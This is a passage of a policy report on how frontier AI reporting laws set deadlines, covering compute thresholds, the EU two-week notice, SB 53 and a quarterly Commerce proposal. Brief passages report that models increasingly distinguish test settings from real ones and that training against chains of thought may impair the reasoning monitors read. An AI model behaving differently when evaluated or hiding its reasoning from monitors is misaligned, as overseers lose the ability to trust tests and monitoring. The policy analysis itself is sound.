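# Reporting deadlines for frontier AI developers: milestone-triggered and periodic reports

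## What do frontier AI developers report, and what can set the deadline?

Reporting rules for frontier AI are laws that require the companies training the most capable models to tell a government agency, and sometimes the public, about the models' size and capabilities, what has gone wrong with them, and what safeguards the company has in place. As of December 2026, two such regimes are in force. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act has bound the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it as close to the Californian law, with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety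 plans.

Legislators can tie each report's deadline to an event in a model's development, to a calendar date, or to both. This choice largely determines how old the information is when the government receives it.

### Frontier models and thresholds

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can then do many different tasks, such as summarising a contract or writing a program. It consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

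"Frontier" is a less precise term. In their write-up of a series of expert workshops on regulation, Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings. It can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or to models above some fixed level of risk, a group that only grows.

Legislators need to identify these models before anyone knows what they can do, and they usually do so by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. A cost threshold works the same way with development spending, while a revenue threshold is based on the company rather than the model. Toner and Fist give three reasons for preferring compute: it correlates strongly with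 capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They also expect evasion, as happened when the US required financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000 and many people split large payments into smaller ones.

### What a regulator could learn at each stage

A company starts developing a model by reserving chips, assembling data and setting a compute budget. A regulator notified at this stage learns that a training run is coming, roughly how big it will be and where it will take place, but not what the model can do, because it has not been trained yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this kind of notice and suggests it could later grow into a risk assessment before training and eventually into prior approval, which rocket launches already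 need.

The next stage is pre-training, the long first run in which the model learns from large amounts of data. The regulator could now learn how much compute the run is actually using and, from tests on snapshots of the partly trained model, get a first measurement of its abilities. The weights now exist and can be stolen, so the company's security can be assessed as it is in practice, not only as planned. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to light, often automated evaluations at trigger points along the way. Signatories define those points themselves, for example by elapsed time, compute used or stage of development.

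The company then fine-tunes the raw model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from this stage and from using extra computing power when the model is run, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A forecast based on pre-training alone may therefore be very inaccurate. This later stage is also where a regulator could first learn whether training has made the model harder to oversee. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, the written-out reasoning that human and automated monitors read for signs of trouble. Anthropic stated that it was unsure how far the accident had affected the reasoning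 of one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Most people expect a safety report to contain scores on tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers get both by evaluating the near-finished model. These results are much better evidence than anything available earlier, but they are still imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test performance and real-world usefulness or risk, and notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real ones.

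Staff also use the model inside the company before release, often to build its successor. From this use, a regulator could learn things that no test reveals: which tasks the model does, how long it runs without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in its proposed disclosures. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it on April 7. Some models may never be generally released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and, as Delaney and colleagues wrote that April, did not plan to make it generally available.

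After a model is released, outside researchers can check the company's claims, and the regulator can see actual use and misuse, including failures that nobody thought to test for. By then it is late to ask for changes, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. Later updates can also alter a model considerably without a change of name, through further training, access to new tools or more computing power per answer. Duties under the AI Act therefore run from the start of pre-training through to changes made after release, according to the summary of the Commission's position in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

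So later reports contain better evidence but leave less time to act on it. A notice at the planning stage comes early but contains almost no evidence, while a report at release is complete but may describe a model that staff have been running for weeks. The reporting lag is the time between an event and the regulator learning of it, and most of the argument about deadlines is over which events should have a short lag.

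### Coverage is one thing, a due date another

Thresholds in AI law mostly determine which companies a law covers, rather than when a particular report is due. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. If it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. The company does not have to tell the state that it has crossed either threshold. Its reports become due for other reasons, such as deploying a model.

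A developer can be covered by SB 53 and still owe California no report unless it has a critical safety incident. Suppose a well-funded start-up with little revenue trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and uses it only in-house. The Act covers this company, but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large developer, so it does not have to submit quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. It also does not have to publish a transparency report, because that is required only on deployment, which the Act defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

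In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission. Meeting the threshold both places additional duties on the provider and sets a deadline for its first report.

### Three kinds of deadline

SB 53 contains all three kinds of reporting deadline. A milestone-triggered report is due because a defined development event has happened or is planned. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A periodic report is due on fixed dates, regardless of events. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The US Commerce Department proposed a federal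 quarterly report in 2024. An incident report is due within a set time after the developer discovers a harmful or dangerous event. Under SB 53, the limit is 15 days for most critical safety incidents.

Reporting deadlines differ in how much influence the developer has over them. A developer chooses when to release a model and, within limits, what to call a release, so it has some influence over a milestone deadline but none over a periodic one, such as the end of a quarter. An incident deadline usually runs from the incident's discovery, and a developer that monitors its systems poorly will discover fewer incidents.

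Milestone-triggered and periodic reports also differ in what a regulator can infer when no report arrives. If a milestone report doesn't arrive, there may have been nothing to report, or the developer may have decided that its latest model was not new enough to count. If a quarterly report doesn't arrive, the regulator can tell that it is late, provided the rule requires a nil report, a short statement that there is nothing new. It is unclear whether SB 53 requires one, because it refers to a summary of "any assessment" and there may be no assessments in a quarter.

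When the regulator received a report on Mythos Preview would have depended on the deadline rule. A report due when internal use began would have arrived in late February, and one due at the announcement would have arrived six weeks later. A quarterly report due at the end of March would have arrived 35 days after internal use began, but that timing would have been luck. If staff had started using the model on April 1, the quarterly report would not have been due until the end of June.

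Some deadlines combine periodic and milestone-triggered reporting. Signatories of the Code of Practice update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, but are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

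### Who reads the reports, and what for

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) was an early attempt to set out a complete reporting system. It was written by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. In their framework, reporting is meant to make people aware of risks, push developers towards safer practice, and let policymakers see enough of the technology to regulate it sensibly. The framework sorts information by who needs it.

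Developers report details of development and deployment, such as the architecture, compute and data of current and upcoming training runs, only to government, because competitors could exploit them. They share descriptions of safeguards and information on risks and harms, including test results, incidents and near misses, with government, other developers, and independent experts in academia and civil society. To discourage free-riding, other developers receive these reports only if they file their own.

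National security specialists in government who learn from a report that a model has new biological or cyber capabilities might call for more evaluations or new governance measures. A rival developer given the same information might revise its own safety policy or emergency plans. The independent experts advise both governments and developers. Kolt and colleagues argue that to act on reports, a government agency needs secure systems, staff who understand the reports, legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They describe this as a new capability for governments that will take significant time and talent to build.

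Existing law implements only some of this. In California, developers send the internal-use summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Developers publish transparency reports on their websites. AGORA's text of SB 53 contains no channel for developers to exchange reports with one another.

Kolt and colleagues left open when reports should be due. They asked whether to set the deadline a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or to require a report when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, which is harder to define. Another open question was whether government should receive reports more often than other recipients. They also noted that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If a worrying result triggers a report, a developer can postpone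 the report by postponing the test. Deadlines that run from the start of training or from a calendar date avoid this problem.

### Fresh information against work

Reports take work to write and to read, which is a reason not to require developers to report everything continuously. The effort of writing a report depends heavily on its content. A notice that a training run has begun might take an afternoon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that even sharing a pre-training risk assessment would add no significant burden, since companies already assess risk when they plan large training runs. That seems plausible for a document that already exists, but less so for new test results. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex benchmarks for AI agents are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, though they add that developers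 already publish such scores with major releases. Toner and Fist worry that too heavy a burden would lead developers to design systems that fall outside the rules.

Regulators' capacity to read reports may be a tighter limit than developers' capacity to write them. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside the chapter, they called for the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the reports, to expand its safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. More frequent reports might not help an office that short of staff, and could cause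 it to miss an important one.

However, there can be a trade-off between how often developers report and how much detail each report contains. The Code normally requires the full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it submits a shorter interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable and any material change in the wider risk landscape, but the detailed test results can follow later.

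## When does a developer know that it has crossed a threshold?

A developer can't meet a reporting deadline if it doesn't know the law applies to it. How early it can find out depends on what the threshold measures. Developers allocate computing power before they start training, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will pass a compute threshold. Revenue and spending are harder to predict when they are close to the threshold, because the totals are certain only after accountants close the books.

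The table shows the tests as of December 2026. California's definitions appear on the website of the California Department of Technology, which must review them every year. The figures for New York's original bill come from Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP | None |
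| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP | Stricter tier only: gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Since amended | Above 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from a model that qualifies | Compute cost above $100 million for the model, or $5 million if distilled; developer's total above $100 million |
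| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Training cost above $100 million |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in July 2026 | Bill, under revision | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion; "very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

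The entry for the amended RAISE Act is based on Kodama and Chen's comparison with SB 53. Their comparison suggests that the amended act uses a revenue test instead of the original test based on compute cost, so California's definitions are a better guide to New York's law than the 2025 bill is.

### The EU's two-week notice

Article 52 of the AI Act sets the two-week limit. In the European Commission's *Article 52*, which shows the Act as of July 2026, the notice is due "without delay and in any event within two weeks", and the two weeks can start as soon as "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold. A provider will usually know this before the model crosses the threshold. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, training takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing power up front, so a provider can know before training ends whether its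 model will meet the threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they monitor actual and expected compute use for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to pass it. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

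Under the guidelines, notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold, even if the provider isn't certain. A provider therefore could not easily defend a late notice by saying that it had never done the calculation. The guidelines don't specify how long before the run the estimate has to be ready.

The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it. Test results come later, in the Model Report.

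A provider can also argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risk and should be exempt from the additional duties. Since the model may not exist yet, the evidence can include forecast benchmark scores. The provider must show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. The duties apply from the time the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

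If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### From a cluster of chips to a date

Providers can estimate compute from the hardware they plan to use. The guidelines give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

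C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, and H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. That peak is roughly that of an Nvidia H100, which the European Commission puts at 989 trillion operations per second in one of its examples. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They pass the EU's threshold after 250,000 seconds, or just under 3 days, and California's after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

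Utilisation is probably the hardest of these numbers to predict. At 30%, the same cluster would need almost 4 days to pass 10^25 FLOP and 39 days to pass 10^26. The developer's estimate of when it will cross California's threshold could therefore be off by ten days, but it can probably still predict that the run will cross it. If it has booked the cluster for three months, the run will pass 10^26 FLOP even at 15% utilisation.

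Suppose a developer using a cluster of this size finishes its estimate the day before the run starts and sends its notice two weeks later. By then the run will have used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold. A developer that waits this long is arguably not giving notice "without delay", but legislators who want notice before training begins would do better to set the deadline by counting back from the planned start date.

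The guidelines also allow developers to estimate training compute from the model's design. For some large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (small chunks of text). A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer should have the parameter and token counts in its plan before it reserves any chips.

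Estimates near the threshold are more difficult. The European Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, above it. Providers must document their assumptions, so the Commission could check such an estimate afterwards, but it wouldn't have received a notice at the time.

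A model can also cross a threshold after its main training run has ended. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. If the developer in the example stops pre-training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model is still below California's threshold, but 3 days of reinforcement learning on the full cluster will take it over. The people running that later stage may not have made the original estimate, so the company needs one running total of compute for each model.

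A company that modifies someone else's model may not know how much compute went into the original. Under the EU guidelines, as summarised in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of that compute. If it can't know or estimate the original figure and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, which the example cluster would reach in less than a day.

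American definitions differ in how they treat a training run that is still under way. SB 53 counts computing power that a company "intends to use" towards the threshold, so coverage can begin on the first day of training. The original RAISE Act applied to a company that had already trained a frontier model and met the spending threshold, so the company might not have known it was covered until the run was over. The FRONTIER Act bill includes developers that have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and doesn't mention intended compute. It is therefore unclear whether a developer one week into a much longer run would qualify.

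### Why revenue and spending give later answers

Because SB 53's stricter tier depends on revenue in the preceding calendar year, a frontier developer whose 2026 revenue passes $500 million in March doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2027. A developer that finishes the year with roughly $500 million may not know its status even then, because it first has to close its accounts and add its affiliates' revenue. This uncertainty affects only companies near the threshold, which are also the most likely to be new to the rules.

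The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would shorten the wait by having a developer work out its status on the first day of every month, using revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. If a developer already meets the compute and revenue tests and its spending passes $1 billion on March 10, it would become a large frontier developer on April 1. Once the Act is a year old, the developer would then have 90 days, until June 30, to publish a safety framework, retain an auditor and register. Those 90 days would also give its accountants time to finish the March figures.

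The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts paid or incurred that are attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence. This is much broader than the cost of training one model. It covers all the company's AI development, including small models and failed experiments, and on a natural reading it also includes researchers' salaries and payments for data.

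The definition applies whether a company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises the money for accounting or tax purposes. A company that buys $1 billion of chips would normally spread the cost over several years in its accounts, but under the bill, the part attributable to AI development counts in full once the company has paid or incurred it. A developer that places a large order could therefore know months in advance that it will pass the threshold, which would be harder to predict if the test used reported profits and losses.

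However, deciding which costs are "attributable" takes a lot of judgement. Suppose a developer trains models on a cluster in the spring and uses it to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. Serving customers isn't on the bill's list of activities, so the developer has to divide the cluster's cost between the two uses. It could reasonably do so by hours of use, by computing power or by what it planned when it bought the chips. For a company near the $1 billion threshold, the method might decide whether it qualifies.

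The revenue threshold is deliberately low, at $50 million over three years, or under $17 million a year on average. The bill would therefore cover companies that spend heavily on AI before they earn much from it, many of which would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. A company with almost no revenue would still avoid the upper tiers of both the bill and SB 53.

These figures may change. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on November 19, but as of November 29 nobody had released the full text.

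Changes in the price of computing power also complicate a test based on the cost of a single training run. In the example above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and exceeds the $100 million threshold in the original RAISE Act. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $97 million and falls below it. A developer with a long-term discount might be exempt while a competitor training the same model at market prices is not.

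### What counts towards the total

All these calculations depend on developers agreeing on what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers don't agree, and that one with a reason to look small can define its project narrowly. The paper proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute, and compares them with the rules in a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major technology companies, and in the draft that the Commission issued for consultation before its final guidelines.

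Casper and colleagues' central principle is to count all the resources a developer uses to produce the final system, including those used on work that the system didn't strictly need. This matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation takes far less compute than learning the same abilities from raw data. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that the company used as a teacher.

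When a model is distilled from a teacher, the Frontier Model Forum's rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission's draft guidelines included it, which Casper and colleagues supported. The final guidelines let developers leave it out, but require them to count the compute used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends 8 × 10^24 on a student, including the generation of its training data. Casper and colleagues would count at least 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the student, but under the final guidelines it stays below the threshold.

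This loophole is less serious when the developer has already notified the Commission about the teacher, because the regulator knows about the stronger model. It is more serious when the developer has bought the outputs of another company's model. The original RAISE Act addressed the problem by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. A student with DeepSeek-V3's reported budget would have exceeded that threshold, so it would have been covered if its teacher was a frontier model.

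It can also be unclear whether discarded work counts toward a threshold. Developers often start a training run, find a problem and go back to an earlier version or begin again. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out abandoned work, because it can be a substantial part of a project. Under the final guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count experiments that helped only by teaching its staff something, and an abandoned run would probably fall under that exemption. If the developer in the example abandons a run after 2 days and completes a new one in 2.5 days, it has used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in all, but its final model accounts for only 8.6 × 10^24.

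If abandoned runs and other unplanned work count toward the threshold, it is harder for a developer to predict when it will cross it. A legislator could require early notice based on the planned budget for the whole project, and then a full count after training. The planned budget would be less exact than the full count, but the developer could not wait for the final figure before giving notice.

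Casper and colleagues would leave two things out of the count. The first is open resources that a developer gets for free, such as a public dataset, since their history is often poorly documented and anyone can use them. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes these. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before development began. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave it out of the count. The EU's final guidelines may allow a version of this loophole, because they exempt the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data without requiring that someone else published it.

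The other exclusion is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data or testing for national security risks. If this work counted, a developer near a threshold would have a reason to do less of it. Casper and colleagues recognise that companies may label ordinary product work as safety work, so they want an auditable justification for each exemption. The European Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming that don't improve the model, but the FRONTIER Act bill expressly counts spending on security and evaluation. A company just under the threshold would therefore get closer to it by hiring more testers, though at the scale of $1 billion the effect on any one decision is probably small.

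Like the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, but in return they want developers to file an itemised report. For each activity, from data preparation to testing, the report would describe the work and its purpose, explain any exemptions and estimates, and show the calculation. The EU notice requires only a total and a description of the method. That is enough to start a deadline, but a regulator who suspected that a developer had left something out would struggle to identify it from the notice.

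Another of their principles is that cost and compute should be independent triggers, so that passing either one is enough. A developer can shift its project from one to the other, for example by replacing machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, with data written by people, which is expensive but takes none. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act required developers to meet both tests, and the upper tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill also combine compute with money. Combined tests keep smaller companies out, as intended, but they also let a developer escape by staying under just one of the limits. Independent triggers would also help with timing, because whichever figure the developer knew first could start the deadline.

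The last principle is to update thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Existing plans are slower. The FRONTIER Act bill would require a review at least every two years. It would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, with at least 180 days' notice, but not lower them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of that threshold among the year's priorities. Quarterly changes might follow the technology more closely, but a developer starting a long training run would find it harder to know which threshold will apply when the run ends.

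### Checking the developer's figures

A developer's own count is hard to check from outside, but if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has records of most of the formula's inputs, including how many chips were rented, of what type and for how long. The cloud company may not know the chips' utilisation, but it can calculate an upper limit on the total computation by assuming that they ran at full speed. A customer that rented fewer than about 28 million chip-hours of the chips in the example could not have reached 10^26 FLOP on them. A customer that rented 69 million could have, and a regulator would have good reason to ask whether it did.

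SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to have procedures for identifying customers that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and for assessing whether those customers intended to train one.

Cloud records may not show whether the customer was training a model or running one for its users. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total, and the biggest developers may own some of their data centres. Invoices are still useful because they don't depend on technical judgement. Casper and colleagues make this point about services bought from outside, where the compute used may be unknown but the cost is clear and an auditor can check it.

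The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first report to the legislature is due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company could determine its status before it starts training or deploying a model, whether the determination could be simpler, and whether someone other than the developer could verify it. It must also consider federal definitions and align with any that Congress adopts, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

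No single test does well on all these points. A developer can foresee its planned compute before training, but an outsider can check it only with access to company or cloud records. Revenue is simple, and anyone can look it up for a listed company, but the figure comes late and reveals nothing about a particular model. Development spending falls between the two, since a company can foresee its large purchases but has to decide how much of each to attribute to AI development. If the department gives most weight to early determination, the obvious test to change would be the revenue test, which could be checked every month, as in the FRONTIER Act bill, instead of once a year. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to make them.

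## How do reports at fixed intervals work?

The most detailed design for periodic reports on frontier AI is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Developers would have reported every quarter on the large training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months, and then answered the department's questions about them.

The proposal came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required the department to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters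 also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The department started with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. By October, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The proposed rule would have made these reports quarterly.

The proposed quarterly reporting rule never took effect. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, as the advocacy group ARI notes, and President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The revocation halted the rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results, according to the IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Three days later, Trump ordered his advisers to look for actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his new policy,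 according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. As of December 2026, developers are not required to submit quarterly reports to the federal government.

The duty was easy to end because it depended on an executive order, which a new president can revoke without Congress. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. If Congress had done so, the president could not have ended the duty by revoking the order.

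### The quarterly timetable

The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) applied to any US company or individual that did either of two things, or planned to within six months. The first was a training run using more than 10^26 operations. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is right at this limit. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

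Notices were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each had to list the activities planned for the following six months.

The department would then send the company questions on at least four topics:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response
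- anything else bearing on the model's safety and reliability or on national security

The company had 30 calendar days to answer. If the department found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time it was still incomplete. If the answers were complete but unclear, the company had 7 days to clarify them, though it could ask for more time.

So only the notice had a fixed date. The more useful information, including test results, was due 30 days after the company received the department's questions, and the proposal set no deadline for sending them. A slow or understaffed department could have received every notice on time and still known little about the models.

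The proposal was also unclear about finished work. Its introduction described reports on activities that "occurred during that quarter" as well as planned ones, but the timetable in the regulation covered only planned activities. If a developer decided on a run in late April and finished it in early July, it would have to list the run on July 15 according to the introduction, but might argue that it had nothing planned to report under the timetable. A final rule would have needed to require reports on both past and planned activities in the same clause.

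### Seven quarters of nil reports

After a company filed a notice, it had to send either a new notice or a nil report affirming that it had no qualifying activities for each of the next seven quarters. After seven nil reports in a row, it could stop until it had something to report.

For example, if a company's last notice of activity was in January 2027, its nil reports would be due from April 2027 to October 2028. A new training run in that time would restart the count.

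Nil reports make it harder to hide a training run, because someone at the company has to be willing to write a false statement instead of just staying silent. The department also keeps a contact at each company for almost two years after its last large project, which is useful if the company starts training again.

However, the seven-quarter duty started only after a company's first notice. A start-up that had never filed one owed no nil reports, so the department could not tell whether it had no large runs or was ignoring the rule. The same was true of a company whose seven quarters were over. To find companies that were ignoring the rule, the department would have needed another source, such as the reports from cluster owners.

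### Why the department chose quarters

The department said it wanted quarterly reports to get timely information on the safety and security of large models and clusters, and because it thought regular dates would help companies plan and make reporting less of a burden. It also asked the public to comment on the frequency and suggest other ways of getting the information in time.

The rule's purpose probably influenced the choice too. The department already surveyed industries that supply the military, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the proposal, presents the new reports as building on those surveys. Officials wanted to know how many companies were developing these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence products. Quarterly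 reports are frequent enough for this, but much less suitable for warning the government about a dangerous model, which was also part of the proposal's justification.

### The worst case

The delay is longest when a developer makes a decision just after a reporting date. The table shows this delay for a run that a developer decides on and starts on April 16, assuming the department replies the same day at every step.

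| Date | What happens | Days since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer files its quarterly notice, which doesn't include the run | n/a |
| April 16 | The developer decides on the run and starts it | 0 |
| July 15 | The next notice includes the run, and the department sends questions | 90 |
| August 14 | Answers are due | 120 |
| August 28 | Corrected answers are due, if the first were incomplete | 134 |
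| September 4 | Clarifications are due, if the department asks for any | 141 |

If a developer decided on July 16 or October 16 to do a run, the first notice would come 91 days later, because those quarters are a day longer. If decisions were spread evenly over the year, the average wait would be about 46 days.

This schedule is slow compared with training. The example cluster needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a run that starts on April 16 passes the threshold in mid-May, two months before the department hears of it on July 15. By then, the run would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer could have finished training and had its staff start using the model.

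Developers usually have to reserve chips and prepare data before they start a run of this size, and the six-month look-ahead relies on this preparation time.

### What the look-ahead repairs

Suppose a developer decides in March to start a run on September 1. It reports the run in its April 15 notice, 139 days before the start. If the department sends its questions at once, it has the answers by mid-May and more than three months before the run starts to ask about security or testing plans. The developer reports the run again in its July notice, so officials can see whether the size or date has changed.

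If a developer decides on a run more than 92 days before starting it, at least one quarterly reporting date will fall in between. The look-ahead will then give the department notice of the run before it begins, provided that the developer reports its plans honestly.

The look-ahead misses decisions made at short notice. It also depends on what counts as a plan, which the proposal didn't define. A developer may have a budget and a provisional chip booking for a training run, but no final approval from its executives. It could leave the run out in good faith, or delay approval until the day after the notice was due. A definition based on the first chip reservation or the first approved budget would be harder to evade.

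The timetable also left a gap for discoveries made during training. A developer may correctly report the size and date of a run in April and then discover an unexpected cyber capability in June. The timetable did not require the developer to tell the department about the discovery until it answered the next set of questions.

Some large improvements might not have counted as reportable activities. The threshold applied to a "training run", which the proposal defined as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This definition did not make clear whether pre-training and later reinforcement learning were one run or two. If they were two, a developer could have greatly improved a model through reinforcement learning without either run passing 10^26 operations.

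### What the public comments asked for

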